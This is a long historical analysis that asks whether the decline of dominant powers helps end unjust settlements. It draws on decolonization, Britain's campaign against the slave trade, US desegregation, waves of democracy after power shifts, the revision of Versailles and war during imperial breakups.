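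In December 1960 the UN General Assembly condemned colonialism by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The United States led the system and had supposedly imposed this principle, yet it did not vote for it. Seventeen new states had joined the UN that year, nearly all of them African. Each colony that became independent could then vote against the remaining empires.

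It is hard to tell whether governments acted on the new ideas or used them to excuse a retreat they would have made anyway. The peoples the ideas left out provide some evidence. The UN applied the word "colony" mainly to lands separated from their rulers by sea. *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization* contrasts them with places such as Wales, Armenia and Eritrea, which some called internal colonies. A recognised colony attracted more outside support, and its ruler could not use as much force without losing legitimacy. Armenia stayed in the Soviet Union until 1991. But distance also makes a territory harder to garrison, so the sea may have mattered for military reasons.

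Many causes acted at once, and the evidence does not support the strong claims that a ruler's decline was necessary or sufficient to end its empire. The United States was near the height of its power when the Philippines became independent in 1946, under a law that Congress had passed in 1934, so decline was not necessary. Portugal stayed in Africa for four centuries after losing its lead, which makes it hard to call decline sufficient on any useful timetable. It is still plausible that decline made independence more likely, especially for the European powers after 1945, but it seems to have mattered most when it coincided with organised resistance and a leading state that would not pay to keep the empire going.

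### What independence left in place

The historian Prasenjit Duara defines decolonization as a transfer of control to "indigenously based, formally sovereign, nation-states" (quoted in Jansen and Osterhammel, *Decolonization*, 2017). The word "formally" leaves open how much else changed.

In *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?*, a Varieties of Democracy working paper, Lee and Paine (2017) studied western European colonies that became independent between 1945 and 1989. They compared each country before and after independence, controlling for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

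Democracy improved sharply, but mostly before independence. On the project's scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.151 five years before independence to 0.295 at independence, then slipped to 0.276 over the next ten years. Most of the gains came during a period of autonomy, when local leaders ran internal affairs and the colonial power kept control of defence and foreign policy. Ghana had such a period from 1954 to 1957. Lee and Paine estimate that three years of autonomy would raise a country's score by about 0.08.

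People in the colonies gained a say in government while the colonial power still ruled, though usually after it had decided to leave. A ruler that never intended to leave might not have held the same elections.

Lee and Paine found no systematic change in internal war, government revenue or income per person after independence. Their estimates for war are too imprecise to rule out an effect, since they are compatible with anything from a steep fall in the odds of a new war to a doubling. The income estimates are much more precise, and they count against both the defenders of empire, who expected ruin, and the critics who expected quick growth once foreigners stopped draining the country's wealth. These findings don't show how these countries would have fared if Europeans had never colonised them.

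Economic inequality between countries also outlasted the empires. Cooper cites a report by leading economists that global inequality seems as great today as in the early twentieth century, at the peak of Western imperialism. He does not put all the blame on former rulers, since African elites have governed for more than sixty years, about as long as colonial occupation lasted in much of the continent. Some spent far more on schools and health than the colonial governments had, while others enriched themselves and jailed their opponents.

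Sovereignty still gave the new states powers that colonies had lacked, such as nationalising foreign-owned industries and renegotiating contracts with foreign companies. Their sovereignty has also lasted, as other states have annexed or recolonised very few former colonies. Poland, by contrast, lost its independence again within 21 years of regaining it.

The borders also outlasted colonial rule, and the new governments upheld them. European governments had drawn most of Africa's borders without consulting the people who lived there, often dividing a single people or joining hostile ones. In July 1964 the Organisation of African Unity, which nearly every independent African state had joined, met in Cairo and pledged to respect the borders that existed at independence. Its members feared that if one government could reclaim land on ethnic or historical grounds, nearly all of them would face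 such claims.

Morocco and Somalia refused to accept the decision. Somalia had been formed in 1960 from a British and an Italian colony, but many Somalis still lived in Kenya, Ethiopia and what was then French Somaliland. In 1977 Somalia invaded the Somali-speaking Ogaden region of Ethiopia and soon held most of it, because a revolution had left the Ethiopian army in disorder. The Soviet Union and Cuba sent Ethiopia weapons and troops, and by March 1978 the Somali army had withdrawn and the old border was restored.

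## Have strong guarantors ended injustices themselves?

Britain spent sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade while it was the world's strongest naval power. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, less than two years after the navy's victory at Trafalgar, and the last big market, Cuba, closed in 1867. By Krasner's dating, Britain was still rising for most of that time. An unjust settlement can therefore end without its guarantor weakening first.

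The slave trade was plainly unjust, since the captives had agreed to nothing. Britain had done more than almost any other state to keep it going. Burroughs (2015) notes in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* that British merchants took roughly 45 percent of all the Africans shipped to the Americas as slaves in the 1780s and 1790s. The navy valued the trade because it trained sailors, and a frigate escorted the last British slave ships to sail legally, in October 1807.

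### What suppression cost

Britain and the United States often helped their own trade by supporting the end of rival empires, but Britain hurt its trade by suppressing the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the suppression cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' untied foreign aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

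Most of the estimated cost is business that Britain gave up. Ships, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05 percent of national income a year, little enough for a rich state to pay for decades. The lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders, accounts for 0.55 percent and lost exports to the West Indies for 0.54 percent. Lost sugar shipping, lost exports to West Africa and higher sugar prices for British consumers make up most of the rest. (The items add up to 1.95 percent, slightly more than the stated total of 1.78 percent.) The estimate therefore depends on what Britain would have earned if it had continued the slave trade, which nobody can know exactly.

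Kaufmann and Pape also put the British dead at about 5,000, most of them from disease. Sullivan, in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade*, gives around 2,000 seamen. Kaufmann and Pape include soldiers, officials and members of inland expeditions, which may explain much of the difference.

### Was it self-interest?

Kaufmann and Pape point out that British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805, and that their share was rising. It fell to 15 percent by 1850, after Britain had banned the slave trade and freed the people enslaved in the colonies. This evidence counts against the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that the sugar colonies were already failing and that abolition served British capitalism.

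Britain's new bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes, and its searches damaged relations with France and the United States. Both facts count against the suspicion of French and American critics that Britain wanted control of the seas. A wish to deny competitors the slave labour that Britain had given up itself is also a weak explanation by the late 1830s, when doing so would have raised sugar prices for British consumers and the planters who stood to gain had little influence left.

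Britons also knew beforehand that ending the slave trade and slavery would be expensive. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose sales in Africa. When Parliament freed the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation, all of it for the owners. Paying it off was expected to require a 4 percent tax rise for ten years.

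The best argument that Britain acted from self-interest concerns its war with France. According to Hurst's *Remembering Abolition*, the lawyer James Stephen persuaded the prime minister, William Pitt, that banning the slave trade could help Britain in the war, because Britain could then claim a right to search ships on the Atlantic. Kaufmann and Pape regard the national-interest argument for a partial ban in 1806 as a pretence that fooled nobody. Even if the argument was sincere, it cannot explain why Britain continued its campaign against the trade for half a century after the war.

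### Religion and votes

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it until the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change mainly to the growth of the Dissenters, Protestants such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many Dissenters believed that God punished whole nations. They saw slavery as one of several connected English sins, along with a corrupt Church and an overbearing aristocracy. Many people took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of God's anger.

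Kaufmann and Pape contrast this motive with cosmopolitan ethics, the view that everyone matters equally regardless of country. The abolitionists knew little about African cultures, had little respect for them, and wanted to turn Africans into pious Christians and docile workers. But the contrast is probably too sharp, because Dissenters condemned slavery on the grounds that Africans had reason and could be saved, which is a claim about all human beings. Still, fear for England helps explain why they would give up so much to act on that belief.

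Committed abolitionists never had a majority in the House of Commons, and before 1806 they numbered only about thirty. But Conservatives needed public support and found it easier to concede abolition than wider voting rights or equality for Catholics. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate. Between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties' vote shares never differed by more than 16 percentage points, so neither party could safely offend Dissenters. In 1841 a government fell after it proposed to admit slave-grown sugar on equal terms.

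Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll". A ruling faction pays for the programme of a committed moral minority and gains legitimacy, though the minority promises nothing in return on other issues. They expect such alliances to be most common when rulers fear losing power. Britain was strong abroad in the early 1830s, but its aristocracy had just lived through riots and talk of revolution. A government's weakness at home may therefore help end an injustice even when the state is not in decline.

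Rivalry with France mostly held abolition back. Republicans supported it, so conservatives associated it with the Revolution, and the Commons narrowly rejected six abolition bills between 1795 and 1805. As late as June 1805, Admiral Nelson feared that a French fleet would attack Jamaica, as Petley (2015) recounts in *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition*. Trafalgar removed most of that danger a few months later, and Parliament acted when Britain felt safer. Abolition also looked patriotic by then, because Napoleon had restored slavery in 1802.

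The enslaved had more influence on emancipation than on the 1807 ban on the slave trade. The research group Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus among historians that the threat of uprisings did little to bring about the ban, and that the ban's opponents invoked the threat far more than its supporters did. But after enslaved people in Jamaica revolted in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. This outraged British voters shortly before the 1832 election, in which they elected at least 140 members of Parliament who had pledged to support emancipation.

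### The patrols and Brazil's law

The British navy kept a permanent squadron off West Africa from 1819. According to Burroughs, the squadron had more than 36 ships and 4,000 men at its peak in the 1840s, and used about 15 percent of the navy's warships. Between 1808 and 1867 the navy intercepted more than 1,600 slave ships carrying about 160,000 people. Martinez writes in *Boston Review* that joint courts of British and foreign judges freed almost 80,000 people. But officials apprenticed some of the rescued in Sierra Leone and shipped others to the West Indies as "free emigrants", on terms that Burroughs finds hard to distinguish from bonded labour.

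Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the slave trade carried an average of 525,000 people a decade from 1811 to 1850, or 2.1 million in all. The navy intercepted the equivalent of less than 8 percent of that total over its whole campaign. The patrols also raised the slavers' costs, and Burroughs thinks they probably spared hundreds of thousands more people the crossing.

Slavers could escape a search by raising the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches. Britain also undermined its own patrols in 1846, when it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than colonial sugar. Brazil and Cuba then grew more sugar, and slavers were soon taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa.

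Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols reduced the slave trade only modestly. The big fall came after Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed a law against the trade in 1850.

Brazil had already outlawed the slave trade in 1831, but the trade then boomed. MacMillan (2012) explains in *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* why the second law worked. In the 1830s the Brazilian government faced five major provincial revolts in six years and could enforce very little. By 1850 a Conservative government had brought the courts and police under central control, and tariffs were paying for a larger navy.

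Britain forced Brazil to end its slave trade. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, and one exchanged fire with a fort. On 11 July the emperor's Council of State concluded that a long conflict would paralyse trade, might encourage slaves to revolt and would leave Brazil exposed in a coming war with Argentina. The slave trade had virtually ended by 1853.

Historians disagree about how much anything besides British pressure helped end the Brazilian slave trade. Leslie Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure ended it, while others have since pointed to slaveholders' fears of revolt and yellow fever. Needell (2002) questions these newer explanations in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*. According to Graden, some historians also dismiss the effect of a Muslim-led slave revolt in Salvador in 1835 because captives kept arriving without interruption afterwards.

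Brazil's experience is nearly the reverse of what the decline thesis predicts. The Brazilian state failed to stop the slave trade when it was weak, then stopped it after growing stronger, under pressure from the still more powerful Britain. Britain had much less success against its equals. It backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and again in 1858, and it suspended its search agreement with France in 1845. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its Civil War.

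### Is the campaign a model?

Some writers still treat the campaign as an example to follow. Defense.info's *When a Navy Draws Moral Lines at Sea* (2026) concludes that "paper rules require steel hulls". MacMillan objects to such accounts, including the historian Niall Ferguson's claim that Britain ended Brazil's slave trade simply by sending a gunboat. These accounts leave out what Brazil did and make the use of force look easier than it was.

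British law itself restrained the navy. In 1817 a British judge ruled that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. In 1840 a naval captain, Joseph Denman, destroyed slave traders' buildings on the African coast, and one of the traders sued him. Denman won, but the case took six years and discouraged other officers.

Political support was fragile too. In March 1850, a few months before Brazil gave in, the Commons voted by 232 to 154 to continue the patrols and treaties. The prime minister and foreign secretary had threatened to resign if they lost, and the vote would still have gone the other way if 40 members had switched sides. If Brazil had held out longer, Britain might have given up first.

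Intervention also drew Britain into conquest. In 1851 Britain installed a more cooperative ruler in Lagos to stop the slave trade there. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed the city in 1861. MacMillan concludes that governments should use force sparingly, if at all, and doubts that any moral cause today could win votes for as long as abolition did.

Martinez is more hopeful because Britain gave other countries the right to search its ships, which made its campaign against the slave trade look less like an attempt to control the seas. But Britain gave up little by doing this, since its own open slave trade had already ended.

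### Cold War pressure and civil rights

The United States, too, was near the height of its power when it dismantled legal racial segregation. Southern states required separate and usually worse schools for black children, and they kept most black adults from voting, so the people who bore these burdens had little chance to vote against them.

Dudziak argued in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), and later in *Cold War Civil Rights*, that competition with the Soviet Union gave Washington a reason to act against segregation. Soviet propaganda publicised American racism while both countries were courting newly independent states in Asia and Africa. Inkstick's *Foreign Policy Lessons from Brown v. Board of Education* reports that the Justice Department warned the Supreme Court in *Brown* that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The Court ruled against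 segregated schools in 1954. Dudziak points out that the government was restricting other rights at the time in its search for communists, so a general respect for individual rights cannot easily explain its opposition to segregation.

A government under this kind of pressure benefits from appearing to reform as well as from reforming. Dudziak notes that the ruling improved America's image abroad whether or not desegregation followed. Almost a decade after the ruling, only about one black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

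The Cold War also helped segregationists, who accused civil rights activists of serving Moscow. The State Department denied passports to the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, both prominent critics of American racism with left-wing sympathies.

The domestic civil rights movement was older than the Cold War. Lawyers for the NAACP, the movement's leading organisation, had been challenging segregated education since the 1930s. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass march on Washington, and President Roosevelt banned discrimination in the defence industry. The movement also achieved much that the *Brown* ruling had not. After years of boycotts, sit-ins and marches, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

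In *Brown as an Anticommunist Decision*, Bell praises the NAACP lawyers but argues that Cold War concerns motivated the *Brown* ruling and other federal support for civil rights. He also accepts that progress would have come without the ruling. His argument best explains why federal officials, who had tolerated segregation for decades, took the plaintiffs' side. It explains the timing of later reforms less well, because the Soviet rivalry lasted until the late 1980s but the main reforms came by 1968, while protest was at its height.

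The two causes also reinforced each other. Protests gave foreign newspapers something to report, and the argument about America's reputation gave activists leverage in Washington, as Dickinson College's *Brown v. Board of Education (1954)* notes. Washington might have settled for better publicity without the movement. Competition with the Soviet Union probably brought reform sooner, though black migration to northern cities, where black people could vote, was already changing the parties' calculations.

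As in Brazil, a strong government overcame weaker ones. State governments directly enforced segregation. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect nine black students from a mob after the governor tried to keep them out of school.

### Decline, rivalry and argument

The decline thesis treats three separate causes as one. A weaker enforcer may no longer be able to uphold a settlement. A credible rival may offer help to wronged people or an alternative leader to other countries, so the enforcer has to compete for support. Argument within the enforcing society may change what its government wants to enforce.

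In the bargaining model, weakness changes the odds of winning a fight or the losses from it. Even if both stay the same, rivalry and argument can make the enforcer less interested in keeping what it holds. The three causes often occur together, as weakness and rivalry did when Thebes defeated Sparta. Defeats also start arguments, as the loss of the American colonies did in Britain.

| Case | Weaker enforcer | Credible rival | Argument within the enforcing society |
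|---|---|---|---|
| Messenia, 370–369 BC | Needed | Needed, since Thebes brought the army | No sign of it |
| Baltic states, 1990–91 | Probably needed | Little direct role | Needed |
| Britain's slave trade, 1807 | Not needed | Mostly a hindrance | Needed |
| Slavery in the British West Indies, 1833 | Not needed, though the ruling class was insecure | Not needed | Needed, with revolt in Jamaica adding to it |
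| Brazil's slave trade, 1850 | Weaker than Britain, but stronger at home than in 1831 | Not needed, but British coercion probably was | Needed in Britain, to keep the patrols going |
| American segregation, 1954–65 | Not needed | Helped, and probably hastened it | Needed |

British abolition refutes the claim that a guarantor must decline before an injustice can end, but it is poor evidence of how often strong guarantors reform themselves. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find, and they knew of no other case that clearly qualified.

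Internal argument also requires people inside the enforcing society who care about the injustice and can make its rulers listen. British Dissenters could petition and later vote, and black Americans had courts, churches and, in the North, the vote. The helots in Sparta had nothing comparable. An enforcer without rivals would not have to compete for support, so ending an injustice would depend largely on whether anyone could argue with the enforcer.

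A strong state acting from conviction can also choose a bad cause. Kaufmann and Pape warn that a powerful state going through a moral upheaval at home might one day pursue, alone and at great sacrifice, a campaign that the rest of the world would not welcome.

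## Does decline favour just revisions over unjust ones?

A weakening guarantor may become unable to enforce any of the settlements it upholds, including those that protect small communities from large ones. Poland, for example, regained its independence as the three empires that ruled it collapsed, then lost it when the victors of 1918 could no longer hold back Germany. Decline remedies injustice only if the good revisions that follow it outweigh the bad ones.

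### Power shifts and forms of government

In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued that hegemonic shocks, which are abrupt changes in the distribution of power among leading states, produced the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. His 2017 book *Aftershocks* traces these waves to the two World Wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse.

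Gunitsky measured power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's population, city dwellers, energy use, iron and steel output, military spending and soldiers. He calculated the yearly change in the American share of the leading states' power and tested whether other countries then became more democratic. He controlled for income, growth, each country's political history and its neighbours' governments, because democracy might also spread between neighbours without a great power's help.

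The article's statistical appendix, *Robustness Checks*, gives estimates for three powers between 1900 and 2000. The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which a power's share rises by 2 percentage points a year for five years. Democracy scores run from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

| Rising power | Average change in democracy score |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.23 |
| Nazi Germany | −0.62 |
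| Soviet Union | −0.47 |

(These figures assume that Gunitsky recorded shares on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same rise would move countries further than the democracy scale allows.)

An average change as small as 0.23 could mean that about one country in 60 went from −7 to 7 and the rest stayed where they were.

The American result held in five of six versions of the main test, whether Gunitsky measured power by the capability index or by economic output. The German estimate is less reliable. It uses only 521 observations, each covering one country for one year, and a version based on yearly changes could not rule out zero effect.

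The American estimate is less secure than its nearly 7,000 country-years make it look. Every country faced the same change in American power in any given year, so the test depends on a single century of American history and a handful of shocks. Grouping the errors by country, as Gunitsky did, doesn't solve this. Much else happened in 1919 and 1990 that could have affected many governments at once.

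### Coercion, inducement and emulation

*Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of the book with Gunitsky, describes three ways a shock spreads a form of government. A rising power can impose its own system, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe in the late 1940s. It can offer rewards, as the United States did with Marshall Plan aid. Or other countries may copy its system because it seems to work. Gunitsky thinks copying drove most of the democratic wave after 1918, since the United States made little effort to promote democracy abroad.

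All three methods can spread a bad system as easily as a good one. Germany's economic recovery in the 1930s made fascism attractive to foreigners who associated the Depression with American capitalism. Germany also used trade and support for sympathetic movements to gain influence, and later used its army. Democracy and communism both spread after 1945 because the United States and the Soviet Union had won the war. Foreigners can learn something about how effective a system is from a sudden victory or recovery, but little about whether it treats people fairly.

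The democratic gains were often short-lived. By 1920 the number of democracies had doubled, and the British historian James Bryce, quoted in Brookings' *Is democracy in decline*, believed he was seeing "a natural trend, due to a general law of social progress". Poland and Lithuania had coups in 1926, and Estonia and Latvia in 1934.

Gunitsky compares such a wave to a stock market bubble. In *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014), he gives four reasons why it bursts. The broad coalition that brought down the old rulers falls apart once those rulers are gone. Surviving autocrats learn how to head off protests. People who have watched a foreign revolution succeed overestimate their own chances. The foreign pressure that encouraged reform fades or changes direction. He also identifies waves that began without any shift among the great powers, including the revolutions of 1848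 and the Arab Spring of 2011, so decline is not necessary for a wave of revolt.

Fascist and communist governments failed in different ways. Foreign armies overthrew most fascist governments, while force kept communist ones in place for decades. Gunitsky concludes in the roundtable that democracy needs a powerful and appealing example to spread across the world, whereas autocracy does not. If so, the decline of a democratic hegemon threatens democracy more than the decline of an autocratic hegemon threatens autocracy.

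*Great Powers and the Spread of Autocracy Since the Cold War* (2021) adds that autocracy can gain from a shift in power in either direction. It may spread when an autocratic power rises, or return when a democratic wave has overreached. The chapter raises the question of whether democracy's recent losses are a late reversal of the gains made after 1991 or the start of a new autocratic wave.

Democracy is only a rough guide to justice between communities. A majority can vote to oppress a minority, and a democracy can rule colonies, as Britain and France did. But people who bear the burdens of a settlement usually have more chance to object under a democratic government, so these reversals count against the hope that power shifts tend towards justice.

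### Did the power shift come first?

Kyle Lascurettes, a reviewer in the roundtable by Hyde and colleagues, questioned the Soviet case. On the capability index, the Soviet Union still scored higher than the United States in the mid-1980s. Its score fell only slightly before 1988, and the steepest fall came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had begun to lose power in eastern Europe. The loss of these governments may therefore have caused much of the Soviet decline, rather than resulted from it.

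Gunitsky replied that he was willing to accept Soviet domestic reforms as the cause of the shock, because the effects on other countries were much the same. This is a reasonable defence of his theory about waves, but it does less to support the decline thesis, which requires the guarantor to weaken before the revision.

Lascurettes also pointed out that Germany never overtook the United States in the 1930s, though he found the evidence of its prestige convincing. He asked why some leading powers promote their own system abroad and others do not. Gunitsky had no full theory of this, but suggested that a power promotes its system more when it feels threatened and faces few constraints. The other reviewer, David Edelstein, doubted that the pattern would continue into this century, because nuclear weapons may have made a sudden change of leadership through war less likely.

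Conditions inside each country matter too. *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe* (2016) sorts 26 countries into three groups by how well they could sustain democracy, based on factors such as literacy, ethnic divisions, powerful landlords and earlier experience of democracy. All ten countries in the most resilient group, which included Denmark and Belgium, were still democracies in the summer of 1938. Of the other 16, only Czechoslovakia still had a working democracy. The balance of power had turned against democracy everywhere in Europe, but this shift did the most damage where democracy was already fragile.

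### The revision of Versailles

Germany had a plausible complaint against the Treaty of Versailles, the peace imposed on it in 1919. The Allies shut it out of the negotiations and threatened to resume the war if it did not sign. They took about 13 percent of its territory and a tenth of its people, limited its army to 100,000 men and kept that army out of the Rhineland, on the French border. They demanded reparations that the economist John Maynard Keynes thought Germany could not pay. They forbade Germany to unite with Austria unless the League of Nations agreed, although they had promised self-determination to others.

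The treaty also corrected earlier injustices. It returned land to Poland and gave France back Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had annexed in 1871 without consulting the people there. Germany itself had imposed a harsher peace on Russia in March 1918. Britain and France had to uphold all of the treaty's terms, both those that deserved revision and those that deserved protection.

Revision began by agreement. Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and a conference at Lausanne in 1932 all but ended reparations. Other requests failed. In 1931 France helped block a customs union between Germany and Austria, and the League never used its clause for reconsidering treaties. German voters had gained little from a decade of mostly patient diplomacy when Hitler took power in January 1933.

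By then the Depression had left Britain and France with less money for defence, and the United States had long since withdrawn from European security. The table lists the main changes that followed, starting with Lausanne.

| Date | Revision | How it happened | Argument for it | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Reparations all but ended | Agreement | Germany could not afford them | The creditors, chiefly France |
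| 1935 | The Saar returned to Germany | A vote the treaty had provided for | About 90 percent voted for it | Anti-Nazi refugees who had fled there |
| March 1936 | Troops re-entered the Rhineland | Unilateral action | It was German territory | France and its eastern allies |
| March 1938 | Germany annexed Austria | Invasion | Many Austrians had wanted union in 1919 | Austrian Jews and opponents of Nazism |
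| September 1938 | Germany took the Sudetenland | Agreement among four powers, under threat of war | Most of its people spoke German | Czechoslovakia, which had no say |
| March 1939 | Germany occupied the Czech lands | Invasion | None based on self-determination | The Czechs |
| September 1939 | Germany invaded Poland | Invasion | Danzig was a mainly German city | The Poles, millions of whom died |

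Many people in Britain thought the early changes were fair. The politician Lord Lothian remarked in 1936 that the Germans were only walking into their own back garden. In the 1939 edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, E. H. Carr treated the Munich agreement over the Sudetenland as something close to peaceful change, but he cut the passage from the 1946 edition.

Guilt about the Treaty of Versailles made Britain less willing to defend its fair parts. Hitler appealed to self-determination until the spring of 1939, and his claims up to then resembled those of Germany's democratic governments. Czechoslovakia also lost its border fortifications when it gave up the Sudetenland, so a concession that some had defended as just made the next conquest easier.

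Weakness only partly explains the concessions. In March 1936 the French army was much stronger than the force that marched into the Rhineland, but French generals overestimated the Germans and the British government would not support a fight. An earlier and more generous revision might have deprived Hitler of a grievance, but it might also have made Germany stronger sooner. In a short account of *Aftershocks* (2017), Gunitsky stresses that the victors had excluded both Germany and the Soviet Union from the Versailles negotiations. Both later offered rival models of the modern state.

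### War when empires grow and break up

Wimmer and Min (2006), in *From Empire to Nation-State*, studied how often such changes bring war. Most earlier research counted only independent states, which left out over half the world in 1900. They used the borders of 2001 to define 150 territories and followed each back to 1816, whoever governed it. Their list has 484 wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths: 296 civil wars, 111 wars between states and 77 wars of conquest.

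For each territory, they dated its incorporation into an empire and the creation of a nation-state, which they defined as a state that governs in the name of a national community of equal citizens. Wars began about twice as often around incorporation as in the decades after it, and more than twice as often around the creation of a nation-state as several decades earlier or later.

Empires therefore brought war when they expanded and when they broke up. In the calmer period in between, people may have stayed quiet because they expected to lose, so the calm is not necessarily an argument for a strong guarantor.

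Wimmer and Min then controlled for income, population, terrain, political instability and other likely causes of civil war. The predicted chance of a civil war starting peaked at about 1.5 percent a year in the second decade after a nation-state's creation. Over the fifty years beginning ten years before its creation, the risk was 25 percent above average. The evidence for wars between states was weaker, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant in the smallest sample.

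The risk of civil war began to rise before the imperial army left, so its departure cannot be the only cause. Wimmer and Min attribute the wars to a change in ideas about who may rule. Nationalists first fight the empire in the name of their people. Once in power, they tend to favour the majority, and minorities resist or look for help across the border. One unjust settlement was therefore often replaced by another that disadvantaged different people. In the data since 1950, a rise of 50 points on a 100-point scale of political discrimination roughly doubled the odds of a new civil war.

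This may partly explain why Lee and Paine found no clear change in internal war after colonies became independent. If the danger of war is high both before and after independence, comparing the two periods will not reveal it.

Modelski's cycle of world leadership did not help Wimmer and Min predict wars between states, which were no more common in his "global war" phases than in the others. A change of ruler makes war more likely, but an earlier study by Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz, which Wimmer and Min cite, found violence in only about a quarter of the territorial changes between 1816 and 1980.

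### Massacre and expulsion

Counts of battle deaths leave out much of the worst violence, because the victims were civilians. As the Ottoman Empire lost its last wars, its government deported and massacred its Armenian subjects. Estimates of the Armenian dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million, and most died in 1915 and 1916. Between 150,000 and 300,000 Assyrian Christians and between 300,000 and 900,000 Greeks also died in the empire's last decade. Hundreds of thousands of Muslims had also fled or died when the Balkan states took most of the empire's European land in 1912 and 1913.

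Ottoman leaders feared that the Armenians would break away with Russian help, as Balkan peoples had done with help from abroad. The empire's weakness was thus part of the motive. Although it could not defend its borders against Russia or Britain, it could still destroy an almost unarmed people within them. Copeland's argument that powers may strike because they fear decline applies here.

Britain, the guarantor of order in India, left in a hurry. It announced in February 1947 that it would leave by June 1948, then brought the date forward to August 1947. It published the new border between India and Pakistan two days after independence. Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs attacked one another across Punjab and Bengal. Estimates of the dead run from 200,000 to 2 million, and between 12 and 20 million people left their homes. The force assigned to keep order in the divided districts of Punjab was far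 too small, and the authorities disbanded it after a month.

Indians had every right to be free of British rule, and the killing during Partition does not change that. A slower withdrawal might have saved many lives, although some British and Indian leaders feared that delay would lead to civil war. The number of deaths can vary widely even within one empire. When the Soviet Union broke up, the Baltic states left with few deaths, while tens of thousands of people died in wars in the Caucasus and Tajikistan.

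### How often did power transitions lead to war?

A change in which state leads the international system can be far deadlier than the loss of a province. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler studied the risk of war between pairs of leading states from the 1860s to the 1970s. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one state was overtaking a rough equal, and in none of the ten in which the states were unequal, or roughly equal without either overtaking the other. Some of the five pairs fought in the same World War, so the five cases are not independent evidence.

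The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison found a higher rate of war. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. The exceptions were Spain's rise past Portugal, America's rise past Britain, the Cold War, and the growth of German influence in Europe since 1990.

Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino had already challenged the reasoning behind such counts in *Lost in Transition* (2009). They argued that true power transitions are rare, that they seldom result from differences in economic growth, and that most have been peaceful. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Allison included rising powers that never caught up, such as the Soviet Union, whereas Lebow and Valentino looked for cases in which one state overtook another. A historian who starts from famous rivalries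 will also find more wars than one who starts from data on national power, because rivalries that end quietly are easy to forget.

Nobody can therefore give a reliable percentage. Organski and Kugler's result still suggests that war is a serious risk, though far from certain, when two powers are close in strength and one is gaining on the other.

A peaceful transition is not necessarily just. Britain made way for the United States around 1900 without a war, while American troops were fighting in the Philippines to impose colonial rule on people who had just declared their independence.

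### What decline selects for

Nothing in the bargaining model favours a just claim over an unjust one. Decline might still favour justice indirectly if unjust settlements need more force to uphold. People will mostly respect a border they accept even if it has no garrison, but they may cross one they hate as soon as the garrison leaves. A guarantor's decline should therefore bring down hated settlements first.

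This is partly right and fits Messenia and the Baltic states. But a fair settlement also needs force when it protects a weak people from a strong neighbour. Czechoslovakia in 1938, for example, depended on outside help as much as any unpopular empire did.

Conquerors frighten other states into combining against them, a handicap that people with limited claims may avoid. Germany remilitarised the Rhineland and took Austria and the Sudetenland without a war, but it then attacked too many countries and lost its conquests. The war that reversed them lasted nearly six years and killed tens of millions of people. It did not restore the Baltic states' independence, because the Soviet Union, which had annexed them, was on the winning side.

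The evidence does not show that decline favours just revisions over unjust ones. Decline reopens settlements that a strong guarantor had kept closed, and whoever is strongest at that moment has the most say in the new terms. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how unjust the old settlements were. Suppose that 100 settlements all reopen and that half of the new terms are just, regardless of what they replace. The number of just settlements would rise to about 50 if 30 had been just before, but fall to about 50 if 70 had been. People living under a mostly unjust order therefore have reason to welcome even random revision, provided that the violence involved doesn't cancel the gain.

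A defender of decline could reply that the revisions it allows are more likely to be just than random changes would be, because a later generation may judge better than the one that made the settlement. Victors write treaties soon after a war, when they are angry and cannot know how the terms will work. Their grandchildren have seen the results and have less reason to want revenge. Moral views can also improve. Few European statesmen at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 objected to colonial rule, but in 1960 no government voted against the United Nations resolution condemning it. If later generations usually judge better, a guarantor that blocked every revision would preserve the mistakes of those who wrote the terms.

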